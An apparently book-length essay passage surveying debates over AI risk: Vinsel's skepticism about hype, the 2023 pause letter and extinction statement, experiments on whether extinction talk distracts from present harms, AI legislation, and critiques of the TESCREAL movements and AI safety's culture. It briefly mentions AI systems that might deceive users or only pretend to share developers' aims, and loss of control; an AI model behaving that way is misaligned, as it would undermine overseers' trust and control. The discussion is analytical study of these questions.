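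Vinsel gave two examples of "feverish visions". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI would eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions put together, and an open letter that year had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Vinsel thought managers could learn little from either about what the tools could reliably do. He was equally doubtful about forecasts of job losses. A widely quoted study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania used the same US Department of Labor database as a 2016 study by Oxford University and Deloitte. The 2016 study's predictions did not seem to be coming true.

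His remedy was what he called organized skepticism. Managers should put off questions such as "How could this evolve?" and begin with "What do we know?" and "What is the evidence?" They should ask how reliable a system's outputs are, and ask for proof when someone says it will help the business.

This was sensible advice for somebody buying software in 2023, but it is less useful for a government preparing for the software of 2030, because it has to ask how the technology might evolve. Vinsel also quoted Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If the second half is true, doubting the early stories is no reason to expect small effects later.

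In his April 2024 newsletter essay "Start Where the Pain Is", Vinsel accuses fellow critical scholars of saying they care about suffering and then studying "barely existing" technologies. Studying new products brings scholars citations, book contracts and grants. Vinsel suggests that they start with something that hurts people now, such as unsafe housing, dirty water or a lack of medicine, and only then ask what part technology plays. The education researcher Neil Selwyn discusses the essay in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

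Vinsel's model is Julia Ticona's research on precarious workers. Ticona started with the workers rather than a fashionable app. She recruited them in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores, and gradually learned how their phones fitted into their working lives. She found that digital access tied these workers into a labour market that profited from their insecurity, whereas participants in debates about the "digital divide" assume that people suffer from a lack of access.

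Selwyn applies the lesson to education. Scholars have criticised emotion-detecting AI and headbands that read pupils' brainwaves, though hardly any schools use either. Meanwhile, students lose time every day to badly designed university platforms. He also doubts that scathing articles kept the headbands from spreading. He may be right, but the critics may also have been what Brown and Duguid called self-unfulfilling prophets, whose warnings help prevent what they predict.

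Starting with present pain corrects an imbalance in what scholars study. If everyone followed it as a rule, however, no one would give weight to harms that have not yet begun, and Roache's reply to Nordmann would apply. What counts as "barely existing" also changes quickly. Selwyn's examples of hyped technologies include facial recognition and self-driving cars, but by 2024 police were using facial recognition and driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco.

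### Checking a claim

Readers can apply Vinsel's idea to any alarming claim about a product by asking whether there is evidence that the product does what is claimed. There can be such evidence even when the company profits from the claim and its critics have repeated it.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a product works as described. The company would advertise it with 95% probability if it worked and 90% if it did not. By Bayes' rule, hearing the advertisement should raise your estimate only to about 21%. The company's self-interest makes its word very weak evidence for the claim, but is not evidence against it. A critic who relies on the advertisement adds no further evidence. Now suppose the product passes an independent test that working products pass 90% of the time and useless ones pass 10% of the time. Your estimate should then rise from 20% to about 70%.

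The claim that online advertising controls people's minds did badly under this kind of test. Törnberg cites research that found that the data companies hold about people is often wrong, that most online advertisements are never seen, and that the ones people do see may have no significant effect on sales. Doctorow adds that Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. This is only one company, and its brands are very well known, so a new business might have fared differently.

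Facebook's voting experiment is a better test because it measured behaviour. The company tried to get 61 million American users to vote, and by Doctorow's account about 280,000 people voted who would otherwise have stayed at home. He gives the effect as 0.39%, but 280,000 out of 61 million is nearer 0.46%, or about five extra voters in a precinct of 1,100. That effect is too small to call mind control, but Doctorow goes too far when he says that American elections are not decided by such margins. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A company that could move half a per cent of voters in one direction in a closely contested state would have dangerous power.

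The studies Törnberg cites also report that the effects of online advertising are hard to measure and often overestimated, so thin evidence of a large effect is compatible with a small one. A product can also do harm without working. Törnberg points out that the belief in behavioural data led companies to build an online world that spies on everybody. Blix and Glimmer make a similar objection about AI in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. They argue that people are losing visas because an AI tool flagged something they said, and that calling AI a scam does not help them.

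Companies' strong claims about AI in mathematics and security turned out differently in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. OpenAI had an obvious interest in announcing this, but nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so the check doesn't depend on either company's word.

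Flaws in software can be almost as easy to check, because the people who maintain a program can often run the attack themselves. A claim about cryptography, the mathematics that much security software relies on, was harder to check. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The statement resembled the announcements that Vinsel taught readers to distrust, because two companies were describing the alarming power of products that nobody else could examine. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Dismissing the claim would have gone beyond the evidence,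 and so would panicking, because the agency saw no immediate threat.

These results show that the answer to Vinsel's question can change over time. A manager who asked in 2023 whether AI could settle a famous open problem in mathematics would have been right to say no, but would have needed to keep asking. The results do not mean that the companies' next claim will be true, and they provide little evidence about what a more capable system would want.

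## The 2023 open letters and the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The open letter that Vinsel counted among the "feverish visions" of 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Two months later another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence about human extinction. Critics responded to both texts in much the same way, arguing that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. This is now probably the most common objection to the whole subject.

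### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It warned of dangers including propaganda and the automation of jobs, as well as a loss of control over civilisation. It also called for more regulation, independent audits and public money for safety research.

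The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that the institute's staff drafted the letter with advice from several heads of AI organisations and two leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The request applied only to the few companies able to train such a model, and FLI suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI. Pranksters added the names of some people who had never signed, and FLI had to tighten its checks.

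The Future of Life Institute (2024) acknowledged a year later that no laboratory had paused, but it celebrated the political progress since, including the European Parliament's adoption of the AI Act.

For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a pause and heard back from 37. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and because they thought the industry was moving too fast. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the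 concentration of power.

Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, so the proportions are unreliable. Still, a signature on the pause letter is poor evidence that someone believed in doom, and some signatories shared the worries of the people who attacked them for signing.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed it when it came out on 30 May 2023. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a member of the US Congress.

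The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. This helped people with different views to sign it, and it lets a government endorse it without agreeing to do anything in particular. The organisers said they wanted experts to see how many others shared the concern. Their director, Dan Hendrycks, did not ask anyone to drop other problems. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he said that governments and industry were already grappling with misuse and misinformation and needed "to also seriously confront" the threat to human existence.

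Within four months of the statement's release, Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in full to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. As president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, she urged the Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. In the same part of the speech, she announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers.

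The speech shows that the extinction statement gave von der Leyen a reason to hurry along a law that already existed, and that most of that law concerned ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing. It is less clear evidence that fear of AI leads to subsidies for AI. A critic could read it that way because she offered the computers as part of the framework she proposed after quoting the warning, but she had already asked for EU money for AI earlier in the speech, while discussing competitiveness, so she might have offered them anyway.

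### What the critics answered

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that compared language models to parrots because they string together likely words without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

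They also objected that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds leads people to blame a machine for what its builders did: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and they wanted a say for people AI already affects, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They attributed the letter's priorities partly to longtermism, an ideology centred on the far future.

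Gebru and colleagues rejected the idea that society's role is to adapt to whatever a few companies build. The charge of determinism is only partly right, as it was with MIRI. The signatories did write about coping with disruption that AI "will cause", but they mainly asked the companies to stop.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, DAIR, and Emily Bender made the same objection to the extinction statement in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Among the harms AI already causes, they listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that AI companies publish "junk science" that directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios. As an example of the result, they cited voluntary commitments that companies made to President Biden in the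 summer of 2023, which they called toothless.

Hanna and Bender's case for present harms has held up better than their account of the technology. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and said the models could not reason. They also said nobody could test OpenAI's claim that its models solved problems missing from their training data, because the company kept that data secret. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, a result that could not have been in its training data. Regulators who had relied on the article's picture of AI would have prepared for weaker systems than they got, though the wrongful arrests were a harm however capable the systems were.

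Jack Stilgoe made the argument from inside STS in "Technological risks are not the end of the world" (*Science*, 2024), where he objected to the apocalyptic framing and called for attention to nearer, more ordinary risks. He had engaged with the other side in 2017, when he discussed how to balance near-term and long-term risks from AI on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies*. An apocalypse threatens everyone equally, so people who discuss one can easily leave out the usual STS question of who gains from a technology and who is harmed by it.

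Nature's editors made a similar argument in June 2023, telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that, as the title suggests, the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. His argument is close to Roache's answer to Nordmann. It explains why the danger deserves attention, but doesn't show whether that attention distracts from present harms.

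### Three meanings of "distraction"

People who say that extinction talk distracts from present harms may mean that it makes the public worry less about those harms, that it diverts research money, or that it diverts legislators' attention. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

Calling extinction talk a distraction also assumes that present harms deserve the attention more. Time spent on extinction is wasted if the risk is tiny, but if the risk is as large as many of the signatories think, a critic who drew attention away from it would be causing the distraction. So proof that extinction talk uses up attention would not settle which subject deserves it.

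### A test of public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

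They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its benefits, and one about its immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

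The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by luck alone.

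| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
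| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, they should lower readers' ratings of those harms. Six of the seven effects on these ratings are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm as well. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

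The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A critic could fairly say that the distraction claim predicts such a fall, because a biased hiring program would look less serious next to extinction. But the fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

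Hoes is unlikely to have tilted the study in favour of existential risk, since she described that worry as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised that phrase but welcomed the result, concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

That conclusion is too broad. Participants read a few headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas the public has been reading about AI for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but editors and committees have limited space and time and must choose between topics. If a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests, readers may become less concerned about the arrests because they never hear of them. The experiment could not detect this effect because the researchers decided what everyone read.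 Hoes put the finding more carefully in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, likewise concludes that the experiment counts against the claim that extinction talk distracts individuals, but leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review discusses the experiment alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

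Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to rouse the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about something in people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They report that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the scenario to their own lives. If they are right, critics have less reason to fear that extinction will dominate public attention, and campaigners worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

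### Research money

The evidence about money is much thinner. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument step by step and checked each step against events up to 2024. Risto Uuk works at FLI. One step is the claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. That is plausible, since ChatGPT came out months before either open letter. This funding was also for products, while the critics' complaint is partly about money for research.

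On research, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis, which found that organisations working on AI ethics had kept their funding. This is some evidence against a collapse, but it covers only the first months after the letters. Both sides could also be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that funding for research on present harms rises from $20 million to $25 million over a few years, while funding for research on catastrophe rises from $10 million to $50 million. A defender can say that money for present harms rose by a quarter, and a critic can reply that its share fell from two thirds to one third, which may matter more for which students enter the field and which experts a minister calls.

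Whether research on extinction risk takes money from research on present harms depends on who is paying. FLI's large donors included Musk's foundation, while DAIR began with grants from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. A donor worried about extinction would not necessarily have paid for a study of wage theft instead. A public institution, however, has one budget and a limited staff, so work on one risk can displace work on another. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the critics' clearest example, because the government openly chose some risks over others. But ministers justified the change by citing crime and national security, so extinction talk may have had little to do with it.

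### Legislation

California is the best-documented case. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored, dealt with catastrophes. It would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their control caused harm or threatened public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained that developers would also have needed a way to switch those models off. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi thought the safety requirements were modest, since a company mostly had to have a policy, publish it and follow it.

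Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models. Michigan Public (2024) quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also worried about burdening California's companies while they competed with the rest of the world. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he said in the same month that he had approved 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days. California's other AI bills mainly concerned deepfakes and the use of people's digital likenesses.

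In this case the legislators had time for both subjects, and the bill that failed was the one about catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence against the distraction claim. They also cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Later events mostly support them. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Within weeks he also signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and includes protections for children. President Trump, who wanted less regulation, revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing both its provisions on bias and its reporting rules for the most powerful models.

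Counting laws can't show what legislators would have done otherwise. If extinction talk kept a privacy bill from being drafted, there would be no record of it. The voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender called toothless could have been adopted instead of binding rules, as the two suspected, or could have been all that a divided Congress would allow. Still, anyone who claims that extinction warnings displaced legislation on present harms should be able to name a displaced bill, and the critics quoted here do not.

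### Shared tools and competing priorities

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the pause letter, argues in a paper that the AI ethics and AI safety agendas share tools and need not compete. FLI says the same about its own work. In its answers to questions about the letter, it listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among its concerns, and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and US action against misleading claims about AI.

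*What Is AI Safety? (2025)* goes further, arguing that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and others. Independent audits, for example, can help with both. An auditor with access to a model can check whether it discriminates between job applicants and whether it deceives its users. A company that has to report accidents will report small ones, which may reveal a fault that would be much more dangerous in a stronger system.

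The critics answer that people can support the same tools and still have different priorities. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, told Reuters that the pause letter set out priorities that benefit FLI's supporters, and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". An audit covers only what its designers choose to examine, so if the companies and their advisers write the list of tests, it may include many questions about biological weapons and none about the people who labelled the data. Gebru and colleagues asked for affected people to take part in the decisions, and a longer list of tests would not meet that demand.

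Some tools also fit one agenda better than the other. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing toxic material from training data may reduce bias but do little about a system that pursues its own goals. Liability deters a company that expects to still be in business after the accident, so it works against wrongful arrests but not against extinction. The two agendas can even conflict directly, since critics want companies to publish how their models work, while some people worried about catastrophe want to keep the details of the most dangerous systems secret.

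## Two studies of the people who work on existential risk

Gebru, Bender and colleagues had blamed the pause letter's priorities partly on longtermism. A year later, in April 2024, the online journal First Monday ran a special issue on AI and power that discussed longtermism at length. In one article, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the wish to build AGI to the eugenics movement. In another, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how people who work on AI safety recruit, raise money and decide what to believe. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors, who thought that a small group of rich industrialists limited what computer scientists could say in their own publications.

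### Seven movements in one acronym

Gebru and Torres call their subject the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of seven movements. In a public conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym saved space, because many influential people belonged to several of the movements and listing them all after each name had made the paper unmanageable. Torres's example was Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Most of the dates below come from Globaïa's simplified guide to the paper.

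| Movement | Beginnings | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; the modern movement dates from the late 1980s | People should use technology to become more than human |
| Extropianism | Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with free markets steering |
| Singularitarianism | The word dates from 1991; Ray Kurzweil's bestseller came out in 2005 | AI that improves itself will soon bring a rupture in history |
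| Cosmism | Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010; an older Russian cosmism dates from the 19th century | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI |
| Effective altruism | The Centre for Effective Altruism opened in 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
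| Longtermism | Philosophers at Oxford developed it in the late 2010s | Our actions matter mainly for their effects on the far future |

Torres describes transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and longtermism as the worldview that ties it together. By one of Bostrom's estimates, the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital. Compared with that number, the 1.3 billion people now living in severe poverty seem insignificant. AGI matters so much to longtermists because it might create or prevent this future, which is why Gebru and Torres treat the promise of utopia and the warning of apocalypse as parts of the same outlook.

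### The line of descent from eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the 19th century. Its followers tried to change the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second followed the development of genetic engineering, which in theory made it possible to alter people within a single generation.

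Huxley links the two, because he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres also find the attitudes of the first wave among later members of the bundle. They cite 1996 messages on the Extropians' mailing list that ranked races by intelligence. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among the existential risks. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that, according to the former effective altruist Carla Zoe Cremer, deducted points from people with an average IQ of 100.

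This is good evidence about transhumanism and disturbing evidence about some prominent people, but it is weaker for the movements later in the acronym. Effective altruism began with global poverty, and much of its connection to Huxley consists of shared members, conferences and donors. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, goes further and accuses the movement's leaders and funders of using it as a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Proving that would require evidence of what the leaders intended, which shared membership cannot provide. The line of descent also leaves out a moral difference. Governments in the first wave sterilised people against their will, whereas most transhumanists want adults to choose for themselves. Torres replies that this "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice, a prediction that may turn out to be right.

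Even if the whole genealogy is correct, it does not show that advanced AI would be safe. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity, but that origin does not make the results less sound when researchers use both methods today to look for racial bias in AI systems. Gebru and Torres could answer that they set out to explain why people want to build AGI, and a history is the right kind of evidence for that. Readers who use the acronym to dismiss a warning of extinction do commit the fallacy.

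The bundle also groups people who want opposite things. Jaiswal's list of figures who share the ideologies, or at least the vision of the future, includes Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop faster. Yudkowsky wants to stop it. Torres told Truthdig that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. A historian of ideas may consider that difference small, but it is most of what a legislator needs to know when deciding whether to permit the next training run. Beard and Torres draw finer distinctions in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, which divides the study of existential risk into three waves and describes the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian.

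Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, perhaps the best-known scientists who now warn of extinction, did not come from any of the seven movements. Gebru said so herself in the Truthdig conversation, and Torres recalled that people in the movement had once struggled to interest the two men in superintelligence. Gebru suspected personal influence, since Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. But people usually hear arguments, good or bad, from somebody they know. Hinton and Bengio had also spent decades building neural networks, so they were better placed than most to judge this one.

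The worry is also older than most of the bundle. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. That was three years after Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism", but 28 years before the Extropy Institute opened.

### Testing a system that can do anything

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on what they say about Huxley. Engineers judge whether a product is safe by testing it against a description of what it is for. AGI has no such description because its builders want it to do everything, so nobody can design the right tests. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

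The makers of a program that looks for tumours in breast scans can specify the patients and the scanners, agree on an acceptable rate of missed tumours, and measure the actual rate. But the user of a general system might ask about a tumour, a tenancy agreement or a nerve agent, in any of a hundred languages. Even if the system passes a thousand tests, the results are weak evidence of how it will handle a new kind of request.

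Testers can partly answer this objection by looking for particular dangers, such as skill at designing weapons or a tendency to deceive, without listing every possible use. A company can also block some uses altogether. But tests that reveal faults cannot prove that none remain, so Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can certify AGI as an inspector certifies a lift. That doesn't mean nobody can build it, and general systems have become much more capable since the paper appeared.

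The argument also doesn't support the view that extinction is a fantasy. Yudkowsky agrees with Gebru and Torres that nobody knows how to make AGI safe and that companies should therefore not build it. They disagree about what happens if companies build it anyway. Gebru and Torres point to biased systems, exploited workers, environmental damage and companies that escape blame for all three, while Yudkowsky expects everyone to die. A system that nobody can test properly might cause any of these harms.

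### How a community decides what to believe

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues took a more typical STS approach. They studied the field's epistemic culture, meaning the habits and institutions through which a group produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. They examined online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community. Its recruiting and research reinforce each other, and its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

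They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good, joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, and starts following forums about AI and the future of humanity. The discussions lead the student to a career in reducing AI risk and then to a job at a technology company building large language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Real effective altruists get such career advice from 80,000 Hours, which calls technical AI safety research a "priority path", according to EA Forum's *AI safety* page.

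Much of the money came from a few people. Ahmed and colleagues single out the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for organisations, research and media in 2022, until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up an older and steadier source, Open Philanthropy. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) counted $196 million in its grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of that concerned existential risk.

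The prizes show how an argument could gain standing without appearing in a journal. The Future Fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that changed the fund's own probability estimates by enough. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming that somebody developed AGI by 2070. An entrant could win by persuading the fund to lower that figure to 7% or raise it to 35%. Entries did not need to pass peer review. Entrants could post their work on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, or publish it elsewhere and post a link.

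Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest and received 135 submissions. According to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, it divided $225,000 among six winners. One winner, David Wheaton, argued that there was less than a 1% chance that AI would, by default, only pretend to share its developers' aims. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community rewards only agreement. But the contest asked for considerations about AI timelines and AI risk, so it rewarded disagreement within the community's own framing, and a sociologist who thought these were the wrong questions would have had trouble entering.

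Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A forum post can be online the same day, and anyone can criticize it in the comments, whereas a journal may take a year to publish a paper, by which time the AI system it discusses is obsolete. But most forum readers have already accepted the forum's starting assumptions, which a referee from another field might not share.

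Agreement is weaker evidence when people share assumptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each well-informed person who endorses a claim doubles the odds that it is true. If five people studied the claim separately, their agreement would raise a listener's probability from 50% to about 97%. If all five got their view from the same book, their agreement would count only once and raise it to about 67%. So if Ahmed and colleagues are right about how closely the community is knit, the number of its members who are worried is a poor measure of the danger. The calculation doesn't show whether the book was right. The study also left out comparable groups such as AI ethics researchers, so it can't show that people in AI safety depend on one another's opinions more than their critics do.

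### Criticism from inside the field

Cremer and Luke Kemp were insiders when they released *Democratising Risk* as a preprint in December 2021. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being in the universe). They consider it the field's founding and still dominant approach, and they say they agree with parts of it.

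Cremer and Kemp begin by criticizing definitions. Bostrom counts as an existential risk anything that would permanently destroy the potential for "desirable future development", and he equates desirable development with technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. They point out the strange result that if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without major new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

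In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" is. He wants people to make the world safe first and then reflect at length on what to do with that potential. But we cannot list the threats to our potential until we know what it is. Journalists have also misreported Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. Separating the two would leave the main warning about AI intact, since Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, whatever else they value.

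They also find an apparent technological determinism, which they note STS scholars largely dismiss. Bostrom conjectured that unless technological development stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Others argue that military and economic competition makes the most useful technologies almost certain to be developed. Writers who believe this tend to recommend developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and to regard bans as hopeless. Cremer and Kemp offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further work.

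The example shows that states can give up a weapon, but rainmaking was never a decisive weapon, and no company was making money from it. The charge of determinism was also fairer in 2021 than it is now, since the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023 and MIRI wants a halt.

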